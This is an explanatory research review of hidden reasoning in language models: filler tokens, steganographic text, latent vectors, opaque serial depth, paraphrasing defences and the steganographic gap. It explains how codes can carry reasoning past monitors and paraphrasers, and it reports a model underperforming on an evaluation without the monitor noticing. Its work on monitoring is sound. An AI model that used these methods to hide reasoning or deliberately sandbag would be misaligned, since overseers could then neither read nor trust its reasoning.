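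The proof also shows how the model uses the filler. Any TC0 problem can be written as a formula about positions in the input, using phrases such as "for all", "there is" and "for most pairs". If the formula has $k$ variables and the input has $n$ tokens, the model uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. The formula for 3SUM, "there are three positions whose numbers add up to zero", has three variables, so this method would use 1,728 filler tokens for 12 numbers. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula, using attention to count how many of the relevant filler tokens have assignments that make their part of the formula true. A formula with more levels therefore needs more layers rather than more filler tokens.

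Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is somewhat idealised. Its attention splits all the weight evenly among the positions that tie for best match, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. The precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the number of filler tokens can grow as any fixed power of that length. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

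They also show that looping adds sequential depth, which filler alone does not. If a model with filler repeats a block of layers about $\log n$ times, it can solve problems that theorists believe lie outside TC0, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. With about $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, it recognises exactly TC$^d$, the class of circuits whose depth grows at that rate.

These results don't show whether a fixed-depth transformer needs the filler, since it might be able to solve all of TC0 without it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler is necessary when every number in the model has a fixed number of bits. With filler, such transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0, a class that is smaller than TC0 because its circuits have no majority gates. Without filler they solve only some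 of those problems, because the amount of work they do grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, and some problems in AC0 need more.

That proof lets the designer choose the model's parameters separately for each input length. If one procedure has to generate the parameters for all lengths, London and Kanade can prove a gain only for a fixed number of layers and a number of filler tokens that grows faster than any power of $n$. When the numerical precision grows with $\log n$, they recover the TC0 result but can't prove that filler is necessary. That would require showing that some TC0 problems need very large circuits, which theorists have long been unable to do. The word "strictly" in the paper's title therefore applies to the low-precision case.

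Filler also can't fully replace layers. London and Kanade show that for any number of layers, a model with some larger number can solve more low-precision problems, even when both models have as much filler as they can use.

They tested the idea on parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The accuracy of a two-layer transformer without pauses had fallen to chance by 100 bits. With one pause per bit, it did much better, and also outperformed a transformer whose early positions could read later ones. But it learned this only with hints during training, which indicated at each pause whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Without hints, none of the models did better than chance at any length. Pfau and colleagues likewise found that a model rarely learns to use filler from the final answer alone.

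Written reasoning allows many more steps in sequence. London and Kanade cite proofs that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write a number of tokens that grows as a power of the input length. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. Nearly all theorists believe that P is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

| Transformer | Problems it can solve | Main assumptions |
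|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers, filler | Exactly TC0 | Precision grows with $\log n$ |
| Fixed layers, filler, low precision | Exactly AC0 | Fixed number of bits per number |
| Fixed layers, no filler, low precision | Strictly less than AC0 | Parameters chosen separately for each length |
| About $(\log n)^d$ loops, with filler | Exactly TC$^d$ | Idealised attention |
| Written reasoning | P | Number of written tokens grows as a power of $n$ |

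The result for written reasoning doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the tokens, so steganographic text could in principle allow as many sequential steps as open reasoning. A vector fed back into the model can carry anything a token could, so we expect continuous latent reasoning to allow at least as many, although none of these theorems covers it directly.

These theorems concern inputs that get longer without limit. A particular model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length, and the theorems don't give the input length at which it will fail. A 60-layer model may well solve every instance of a problem outside TC0 that it is given in practice.

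### More positions in place of more layers

Filler adds a little depth if we count the rounds of addition inside attention as serial steps. Attention adds up contributions from many positions, and a computer that adds numbers in pairs needs about $\log_2 n$ rounds to add $n$ of them. Doubling the number of positions therefore adds one round to each sum over the text, and going from a thousand positions to a million adds only about ten.

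A bigger effect is that extra positions can reduce the number of layers each step needs. Suppose a model needs five layers for a multiplication when it has only a few positions, but three when it can spread the work over many. In 60 layers, it can then do 20 multiplications in a row instead of 12, with no change to the architecture. This stops working only when each step already takes as few layers as possible.

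Width can also allow a method with fewer sequential steps. In the shell game from the steganography experiments, a model can follow the ball through one move after another, so eight moves take eight steps. But it could also combine the first move with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, without knowing where the ball is. Each combination is a short table showing where the ball would end up from each of the five cups. Repeatedly combining the results in pairs gives one table for all eight moves after three rounds in total, and the model then only has to look up the ball's starting place. Sixteen moves would take one more round.

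In a long enough game, the model still runs out of layers, as the theory predicts for this game, but the number of layers needed grows slowly with the number of moves. The method depends on the tables being small. If the moves changed a chess position, a complete table would need an entry for every possible arrangement of the pieces, and no realistic amount of filler would be enough.

GPT-6 Astra's results with filler suggest that width can matter in a frontier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics without written reasoning, and that adding 500 counting tokens raised the score by 12.4 percentage points. If those tokens helped by giving Astra more room to compute, it already had enough layers to solve the extra problems but too few positions. The test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the shift in attention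 that Baherwani and colleagues suspected in Qwen3-235B. On one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten counting tokens instead lowered Astra's score by 14.2 points.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of depth, because layers differ and new architectures may not have clear layers at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define opaque serial depth using circuits. They draw everything that happens while a model answers as one large network of operations and mark the points that a person could interpret, usually the tokens. Opaque serial depth is then the longest chain of operations between marked points:

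$$D = \max_u \ \min_{C} \ \operatorname{depth}(C),$$

where $u$ is a marked point and $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $u$ from other marked points. Taking the minimum over circuits prevents a wasteful implementation from making a simple calculation look deep. The size limit excludes cheats such as an enormous table with the right answer for every possible input.

An addition, a multiplication or any simple function of a single number adds one to the depth. For example, a neuron that multiplies four inputs by their weights, adds the results and applies such a function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, since adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds. Nobody can realistically find the shallowest circuit for a whole language model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of the circuit that the model's design implies, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

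For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, they get

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The second term is small because only ten layers attend to the whole text, and each of these sums over it twice. The other 52 attend to a fixed window of recent tokens. At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the text adds 20 to this, or less than 0.2%.

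More parameters don't necessarily mean more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number per token. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs reduce depth. However, some of the difference comes from the number of layers (28 against 48) and from a text length of only 512 tokens.

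Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed a more specific version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ operations. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, their approximation is

$$D \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right).$$

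The brackets around the logarithms mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from the large sums in each layer. Four of these are over roughly the width of the vector, and one is over the length of the text. The 17 covers the smaller operations.

Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 1,024 tokens. Since $2^{13}$ is 8,192 and $2^{10}$ is 1,024, the depth of one pass is

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 10 + 17) = 60 \times 79 = 4{,}740.$$

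If filler doubles the length of the text, the 10 becomes 11 and the depth rises to 4,800. Even with about a million tokens, the depth would be only 5,340. But if the model takes 100 latent steps, each starts from the vector the previous step produced, so the depth is about 100 × 4,740 = 474,000.

| What the model does | Total positions | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 1,024 | 4,740 |
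| Answers after 1,024 filler tokens | 2,048 | 4,800 |
| Writes 100 tokens of reasoning | 1,024 | 4,740 |
| Runs the whole stack twice per token | 1,024 | 9,480 |
| Takes 100 latent steps | 1,024 | About 474,000 |

The model that writes its reasoning also performs a long chain of operations, but its tokens divide the chain into pieces of at most 4,740 operations. Someone who wants models to be both capable and readable would therefore want high total depth and low opaque depth.

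These figures are comparable only when they come from the same method. Redwood's version lets one operation do more, so it gives a depth of at most 73 for a layer with windowed attention in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count gives 169. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

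The measure also gives all operations the same weight, regardless of how much computation they take. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth per layer because of long chains of operations that take very little computation, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to a flaw in their definition. Depth is also only an upper limit, since a model may not use all the depth available to it, as with Coconut's latent steps on ProsQA.

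### Hidden steps in readable-looking text

Opaque serial depth can greatly understate how many sequential steps steganographic reasoning hides. The count depends on which points people mark as interpretable, and a token of ordinary text normally qualifies. Suppose the 60-layer model uses 100 tokens about ferns to work through a hidden problem. The depth is still 4,740 because the count restarts at every token. But for a reader who doesn't know the code, the unreadable chain could be as deep as the one for 100 latent steps.

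Sheffield and colleagues accept this gap deliberately because they want to determine a model's depth before training starts, when nobody can know how it will use its words. In their version, a token counts as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from human-understandable data, and if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning or altered the model to use tokens as a code for another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a token's status, even when it garbles the chain of thought. Only a more drastic change would do so, such as training a model to pack another model's internal states into its text.

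Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave more room for judgement. One of their tests for an interpretable point is whether a reader can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. If readers couldn't do this with the fern text, an analyst could stop marking those tokens as interpretable, and the depth would rise to about 474,000. But the analyst needs to know what to ask, and nothing in well-disguised text suggests that it contains an arithmetic problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory support undetectable steganography, and expect that fine-tuning a model for it would eventually work.

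The two versions can also give different depths for the same architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat soft tokens as interpretable because they are made of ordinary token probabilities, so 100 soft steps would leave the depth at 4,740. Sheffield and colleagues treat the blended embeddings as a new kind of output, so the same 100 steps would have a depth of about 474,000. A low figure is therefore informative only alongside a list of the points counted as interpretable.

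### Do hard tasks force reasoning into the text?

Depth matters mainly because of Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring, which is that a hard enough task forces an ordinary language model to write down some of its steps. Sheffield and colleagues apply this argument to dangerous tasks, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside an AI company. A model could consider many plans in parallel, but it would probably need to develop and revise one of them step by step.

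Each kind of hidden reasoning affects a different part of this argument. Latent vectors remove the need to write anything. With disguised text, the model still has to write, but the monitor may fail to interpret the text. The argument still holds for filler tokens, but the model may be able to do more before it has to write.

There is some experimental support for the argument when a task needs written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who tested models on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor while still performing well. The tests don't establish which tasks need written reasoning, and the set of such tasks shrinks as models improve.

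No-CoT time horizons are an attempt to measure the current limit. In *Think Fast*, Gould and colleagues (2026) had models answer tasks of many lengths without written reasoning, then fitted a curve showing how accuracy falls as the time a person would need increases. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour. *Think Fast* forecasts that models could reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

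GPT-6 Astra may already have reached that point. The follow-up puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first depends heavily on assumptions.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left the researchers with too few hard tasks to see where it fails. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the horizon fell to 19 minutes. When they left out the saturated benchmarks instead, it was 9 minutes. Varying the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

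One commenter objected that the fitted curve didn't predict these failures. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people much less time, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do days of work without writing anything. That assumption is sensible, but it makes the 19 minutes partly a guess. Some of the public benchmark problems may also have appeared in Astra's training data, which would make the estimated horizon too long.

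Direct comparisons on the same benchmarks are firmer evidence that something changed. The table gives accuracy without written reasoning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Predicting the result of a program test | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
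| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake. It also improved a lot on several similar tasks, which depend more on doing steps in order than on knowing many facts. It improved only a little on sudoku and KenKen, so it still has clear limits. Astra also had a different prompt, written to stop it from reasoning before it answered, which may account for a little of the difference.

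Human working time isn't a measure of serial depth, though. A person might spend half an hour looking up facts that a model recalls at once, or checking a hundred cases that a model can check in parallel. So a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can privately do 30 minutes of planning. Astra's horizon also drops to about a minute and a half if we require 80% accuracy instead of 50%, even with the same imaginary tasks included.

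Another commenter worried that a model could repeat this kind of hidden planning any number of times during a long task. In an ordinary transformer, these episodes don't automatically combine into one longer sequence of reasoning, because the model can carry a plan back to the first layer only by putting some information about the plan into a token. That token could be part of an action, such as a file name in a program, so a monitor would need to examine the model's actions as well as its chain of thought.

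It isn't clear how much of Astra's improvement comes from extra depth. OpenAI says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but neither model's architecture is public, so this gives no absolute figure. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit OpenAI's statement.

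That would be a large change by recent standards. Depth in open-weight models has grown slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues found none with written reasoning above 17,000. They estimate that doubling depth with loops would equal years of ordinary scaling. It would still be tiny compared with what 100 latent steps add. (A looped model that shares its cache between loops could gain depth with every token, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra does.)

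Better training, more parameters and better use of existing layers could also explain the scores. Models can get much more out of the same depth, so keeping depth constant doesn't stop hidden reasoning from growing. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which seems right. Developers can use depth to determine before training whether an architecture permits very long chains of hidden reasoning, and can use the tests after training to see what the model does with the depth it has.

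OpenAI uses a version of the argument from hard tasks in its assessment of Astra. The company has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, so it infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That inference is reasonable for an architecture with limited depth, but some harmful behaviour needs little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitor detecting it.

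## What does paraphrasing the text do to each kind?

Limiting a model's depth does little against disguised text, so the usual countermeasure is to reword the reasoning. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrites it with the same meaning, and the first model continues from that version instead of its own.

Suppose a model has hidden the number 81 in a paragraph about ferns by choosing between words such as "damp" and "moist" or "pot" and "container". A paraphraser keeps the advice about ferns but chooses those words again, so the model can no longer recover 81 and multiply it by 3.

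Developers can use paraphrasing as a defence by running the paraphraser whenever the model is in use. Researchers can use it as a test by comparing the model's accuracy with and without rewording. If accuracy falls with rewording, the model may have relied on something in the original wording.

The defence works only if the text is paraphrased before the model reads its code back. If the paraphraser rewords the text every thousand tokens, the model can still use a code within each block and loses only the coded information it would have carried into the next one.

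Developers also have to decide whether to paraphrase during training. Doing so would push a model to reason in a form that the paraphraser can interpret, but the model might learn a code that survives paraphrasing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If the model then performs as well as before, it probably doesn't depend on a code. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one.

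### The first experiments

Lanham and colleagues tested paraphrasing in 2023, on the same assistant and the same eight sets of questions as in their filler experiment. Another model reworded the first sentence of a chain of thought, or the first two, and so on. The assistant then wrote the rest and answered. The paraphraser didn't see the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. Lanham and colleagues didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and any paraphrase would keep it.

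Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the tasks, however many sentences the paraphraser reworded. "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" concludes that the exact phrasing is unlikely to explain why a chain of thought helps. The evidence is strongest for the algebra problems in AQuA, the only set where written reasoning had helped much. On the others, a hidden code could have contributed almost nothing. The chains were also short, averaging four sentences, and the assistant could have put a new code into the sentences it wrote after the paraphrase.

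Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied a model that did have a code. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. Each user stated their birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model first had to work out the election year. It matched the user 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% after it learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductions, each of which stood for an election year. Random introductions from the same list didn't help, so the gain came from the encoded year and not from the extra tokens. The code held only one value, and the model failed to learn it in two of the six training runs.

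To find out how much a better code could get past a paraphraser, they wrote the codes themselves. A program answered a question while hiding a random message in the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer, and another program tried to recover the message. Some codes slightly shifted the probabilities of words. Others used a choice of 16 introductions, an invented age from 0 to 63 or made-up acronyms. If a share $f$ of $n$-bit messages arrives intact, the number of bits that get through per answer is about

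$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1),$$

where $H(f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given message arrives intact (at most one bit).

A 30-bit message that survives in one answer out of ten therefore counts as about 2.5 bits. The formula treats every message that doesn't survive as completely scrambled, so it gives a slight underestimate, but two other methods gave similar results.

Some codes carried many bits before the paraphrase, but afterwards almost all of them carried fewer than two bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Most of the few that still carried more than one bit made the answers noticeably worse.

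Paraphrasing worked better when the paraphraser was shown the question and told to keep only what was relevant. A paraphraser given the question can leave out an invented age, which an ordinary one has to preserve because it is part of the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt also penalised answers that looked suspicious, since a paraphraser that removes nine out of ten long acronyms still lets a few bits through on average. But an encoder that first checked its own answers for suspiciousness got about two bits past both defences.

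At 3 bits per kilobyte, a long hidden calculation would be very slow. In the shell game from the steganography experiments, the ball's position under five cups takes 2.3 bits, so the model would need almost 800 characters for each move. A number below 100 would need over two kilobytes. However, some harmful uses need only one bit, such as signaling whether the model thinks someone is watching.

### Dots, disguised text and vectors

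Filler tokens carry no message that paraphrasing could destroy. A paraphraser given 25 dots might return them unchanged, delete them or replace them with something else. Different regular fillers helped about equally in the two models that Brauer and colleagues tested, so swapping dots for numbers should make little difference in those models. Any loss in performance would come from having fewer positions or a less regular sequence. Researchers need to shorten or remove the filler to find out whether a model uses the positions.

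Rewording erases what the model stored at the old positions, because the software has to compute new keys and values for the new text. A copy of 81 in the KV cache would be gone, but the model can still read the question and compute 81 again at the new positions.

The same applies to an ordinary chain of thought. A model could work on something else at the positions of its visible words, and it could do so equally well after a paraphrase of similar length, so an unchanged score after rewording is no evidence against such hidden work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, which gains a little from filler such as "1 2 3". Anthropic considers it a much smaller risk than a hidden code because the computation has to be almost entirely parallel.

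Whether paraphrasing removes a steganographic code depends on where the model puts it. A paraphraser can remove a code in punctuation, formatting or the choice between synonyms. If the model encodes 81 in which ferns it recommends, or in the order of its advice, a faithful paraphrase may well preserve it. For example, a paraphraser could not change the knapsack packings in Schulz and colleagues' experiments without changing the answer. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that signals in reasoning behaviour, such as whether a step warns of a possible failure, survive ordinary paraphrase better than keywords do, though paraphrasing that targets the specific behaviour greatly reduces them.

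An unchanged score therefore shows that the model didn't need whatever the paraphraser destroyed, at least on the tasks tested. It doesn't rule out a code carried by the text's content.

Paraphrasing doesn't affect continuous vectors, because there is no text between the latent steps. In a model like Coconut, a paraphraser could reword only the question or the final answer, so we can't learn anything about the vectors from the model's score after paraphrasing. To test the vectors, researchers have to replace or swap them, as Zhang and colleagues and Kshirsagar did.

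### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Rewording a model's text while it works can lower its accuracy even if the text contains no hidden message, because the text no longer looks like the model's own. In an early experiment, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to split its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%.

Fabien Roger therefore designed a different test, which Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes. It paraphrases training data instead of live reasoning:

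1. Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, following rules that standardised the style.
3. He fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the model before its reasoning training) on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. He compared the accuracy of the two copies on MATH.

If the original model had learned a useful code during reinforcement learning, only the copy trained on the originals could have picked it up. The two copies scored almost the same, so Roger concluded that encoded reasoning doesn't play a significant role on MATH. Smaller base models scored much lower but also showed little difference between originals and paraphrases. Results were somewhat worse when the paraphraser worked on the text in chunks, which made the style less consistent.

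Roger also trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and another to answer with no reasoning. Both did poorly, so the written reasoning must do more than supply extra positions, although the positions may still contribute something.

In a third variation, deleting 5% of the words at random lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. This could mean that the text contained a fragile code, or that models have difficulty learning from damaged text. The losses were about the same for original and paraphrased reasoning, which favours the second explanation.

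Anthropic later repeated the main test on Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). The paraphraser was based on Claude Sonnet 4 and had a new prompt, because the earlier paraphraser had copied too many long passages. The data were 11,000 mathematics transcripts, and the two copies again performed about equally well, this time on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Anthropic took the transcripts from a version of the model before the final one but after most of the reinforcement learning, and expects any encoded reasoning to emerge gradually.

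Anthropic concludes that whatever the paraphraser removed made no meaningful difference to performance, so most of the information the model uses in mathematics is likely to be understandable to people. The first claim follows from the result, but the second also requires that people can understand whatever survives a paraphrase, which the test doesn't check.

The *Risk Report* makes the stronger claim that the result shows Opus 4.6 can do mathematics just as well when a paraphrase replaces its thinking. The experiment instead trained new copies of the base model on old transcripts, and each copy then wrote its own reasoning.

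Anthropic also expects the result to hold for other subjects, because mathematics should benefit more than most from encoded reasoning. This expectation is reasonable for a code that a model learns because it makes reasoning more efficient. But a model has no incentive to conceal its mathematics, so the test would miss a code used only to conceal other reasoning.

### Codes that survive

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that Anthropic's test relies on the paraphraser to remove the code. If the code survives, both copies can learn it and score the same. They would also score the same if neither learned the code from a limited number of examples. The test could also wrongly indicate a code if the copy trained on paraphrases did worse because the paraphraser dropped honest steps or produced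 text that is harder to learn from.

They tested the first of these objections with a model that summarises loan applications. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to mark in each summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to read the mark back when deciding on the loan. In their artificial data, nationality determined the right decision completely, while the financial details alone gave about 70% accuracy.

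One paraphraser used a mild prompt adapted from Roger's. The other was told to disrupt every place where information could be hidden while keeping the meaning. Before its text was paraphrased, the model made the right decision every time. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| How the summary marks nationality | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
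| Numbered or bulleted list | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. It left the capital letters alone, although they are about the easiest code to destroy. The aggressive paraphraser did much better on the codes that used formatting and wording but hardly affected the two that used meaning. Its 38% decoding accuracy for "employment" or "job" is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably tended to reverse the code rather than erase it. A model that knew about the reversal could still have recovered some information.

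These results make an unchanged score less reassuring, but they don't overturn Anthropic's conclusion. Anwar and colleagues planted the codes through training and tested the mild paraphraser on loan summaries, with a prompt that Anthropic has since changed. They also didn't run the later steps, so we don't know whether a new copy would have learned the surviving codes.

The results also don't contradict Roger and Greenblatt's limit of about two bits per answer. Encoding nationality takes one bit, and one bit per summary was enough to decide every loan.

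### The cost to honest reasoning

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared originals with paraphrases judged that the aggressive paraphraser had distorted the content in 16% of cases, against 3% for the mild one. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half". On summaries without any code, the aggressive paraphraser raised accuracy from 71% to 74% on loans that should be accepted, but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the loss of exact figures, which had often been the reasons for rejection.

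Overall accuracy fell by only three points, so checking only the total would have missed most of the problem. If a model did worse after this kind of rewriting, researchers couldn't tell whether the rewriting had removed a hidden code or facts the model needed.

Roger and Greenblatt measured an 8% drop in performance when GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded answers to general instructions. On mathematics the drop was very small, but the judge rated how good the working looked and ignored whether the final answer was right. Rewording GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the price in October 2023. It added about 50% to the waiting time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

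A trusted paraphraser also has to be weaker than the model it checks, or it might recognise a code and preserve it. This limits what it can change. In a program, for example, it may suspect that the order of two function calls carries a message but not know whether it can safely swap them. It might also recognise that the choice of a large prime number could hide something but be unable to find another prime. Developers could reduce such choices by penalising unusual examples and enforcing strict coding standards.

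### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden information by its usefulness to different readers. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both try the same task with and without the suspect text. The usable information for each reader is the improvement that the text brings:

$$I = U_{\text{with text}} - U_{\text{without text}},$$

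where $U$ is the best score that the reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and its normalised form divides this by the Receiver's improvement:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

If the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, which means three quarters of the Receiver's gain is unavailable to the Sentinel.

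In the simplest experiment, the Receiver saw ordinary reasoning and the Sentinel saw the same text with some words in Rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the two models were equally capable, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with every word encoded. When the Sentinel was weaker, the gap was sometimes negative, because readable reasoning could help the weaker model more.

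They also used reinforcement learning to train models that used codewords to track whether a coin showed heads or tails. One used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". With a Sentinel that knew no codewords, the gap was 0.70 for the smaller code and 0.92 for the larger. It fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel knew half of the larger code, and to about zero when both readers were the same model.

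A third experiment came closer to a model that writes in a code of its own. GPT-4.1 was trained to reason in a cipher while it inserted a backdoor into a program, and other models were then asked to find the secret input that opens the backdoor. The gap between the Receiver and the Sentinels grew as GPT-4.1 trained on more examples. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, the stronger model, so similarity to the Receiver may matter as much as ability.

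The gap depends on the task, and researchers who choose the wrong one could miss a code completely. On mathematics problems, the gap stayed near zero because rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so a Sentinel could still use the numbers in an encoded trace. The gap rose sharply when the task was to detect whether the trace mentioned being evaluated.

A small gap can also mean that the information isn't hidden. In another loan experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to write positive summaries for one nationality and negative ones for the other. The trained model could then predict the biased decisions from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, but so could a base model. Tone encoded nationality, but this gave the Receiver no advantage. By this measure, a code in the content may not be steganographic, even if it survives every paraphrase.

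The measure can also improve the paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to reword the coin traces, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it when the Receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser almost closed the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the Sentinel. In effect, it translated the code rather than destroying it, so a monitor can read the reasoning without the model's performance suffering. However, this training required a task with known answers and a model that already used the code.

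All this assumes that the text holds the information. Filler could produce a large gap without carrying any message, because a Receiver might gain 30 points from a row of dots while a Sentinel that can't use filler gains nothing. Swapping in the dots from another question would reveal this, because the dots are identical and the Receiver's gain would remain. The measure also needs a signal that both models can read, and one model normally couldn't read another's latent vectors.

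## What can a monitor see in each case?

A monitor that looks for hidden reasoning has to detect that a model may be reasoning out of sight and work out what the reasoning is about. A method can do well at one of these tasks and be useless for the other.

A simple program could flag a row of 25 dots. But the dots contain nothing to read, so a monitor that has only the text can't learn anything more from them. A program that flags dots would also miss any hidden reasoning at the positions of ordinary words.

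The paragraph about ferns contains the 81, and a monitor with the code could read it. Without the code, the monitor has no reason to suspect a hidden message.

With continuous latent reasoning, the developer knows from the architecture that the model takes, say, six steps before it answers, so it doesn't have to detect them. But the steps have no text for a monitor to read. Outsiders may not know the architecture. The public, for example, learned about GPT-6 Astra's looped layers from press reports.

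| Kind | Can a monitor notice it? | Does the text hold the content? | Where else could it look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Usually, if the tokens are obviously empty | No | Internal states at the filler positions |
| Steganographic reasoning | Rarely, if the disguise is good | Yes, in code | Internal states where the model decodes its text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Yes, from the architecture | No | The vectors |

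The last column is partly a prediction. Researchers have recovered intermediate values from filler positions (Brauer et al.) and from latent vectors. For disguised text, the model must turn the fern paragraph back into some internal form of 81 before multiplying by 3, so the 81 should be readable in the model's internal state. This follows from how the model works, but nobody seems to have tested it.

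### What actions reveal

A monitor that reads only a model's actions sees the same thing in all three cases. If a model deletes a company's backups, the command appears in the log whether the model planned it using filler tokens, steganographic text or latent vectors. OpenAI expects this kind of monitor to flag many of the most severe forms of misbehaviour, because the actions are so destructive that they are enough to reveal it.

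A monitor that sees only a model's actions has much more trouble when a harmful action looks like an honest one. A model may do badly on a safety test deliberately or because it lacks the ability, and the wrong answers look the same either way. The monitor also can't see the model's planning, so it gets no warning before the model acts.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much monitors lose without the reasoning. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and it uses 13 evaluations of three types:

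- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

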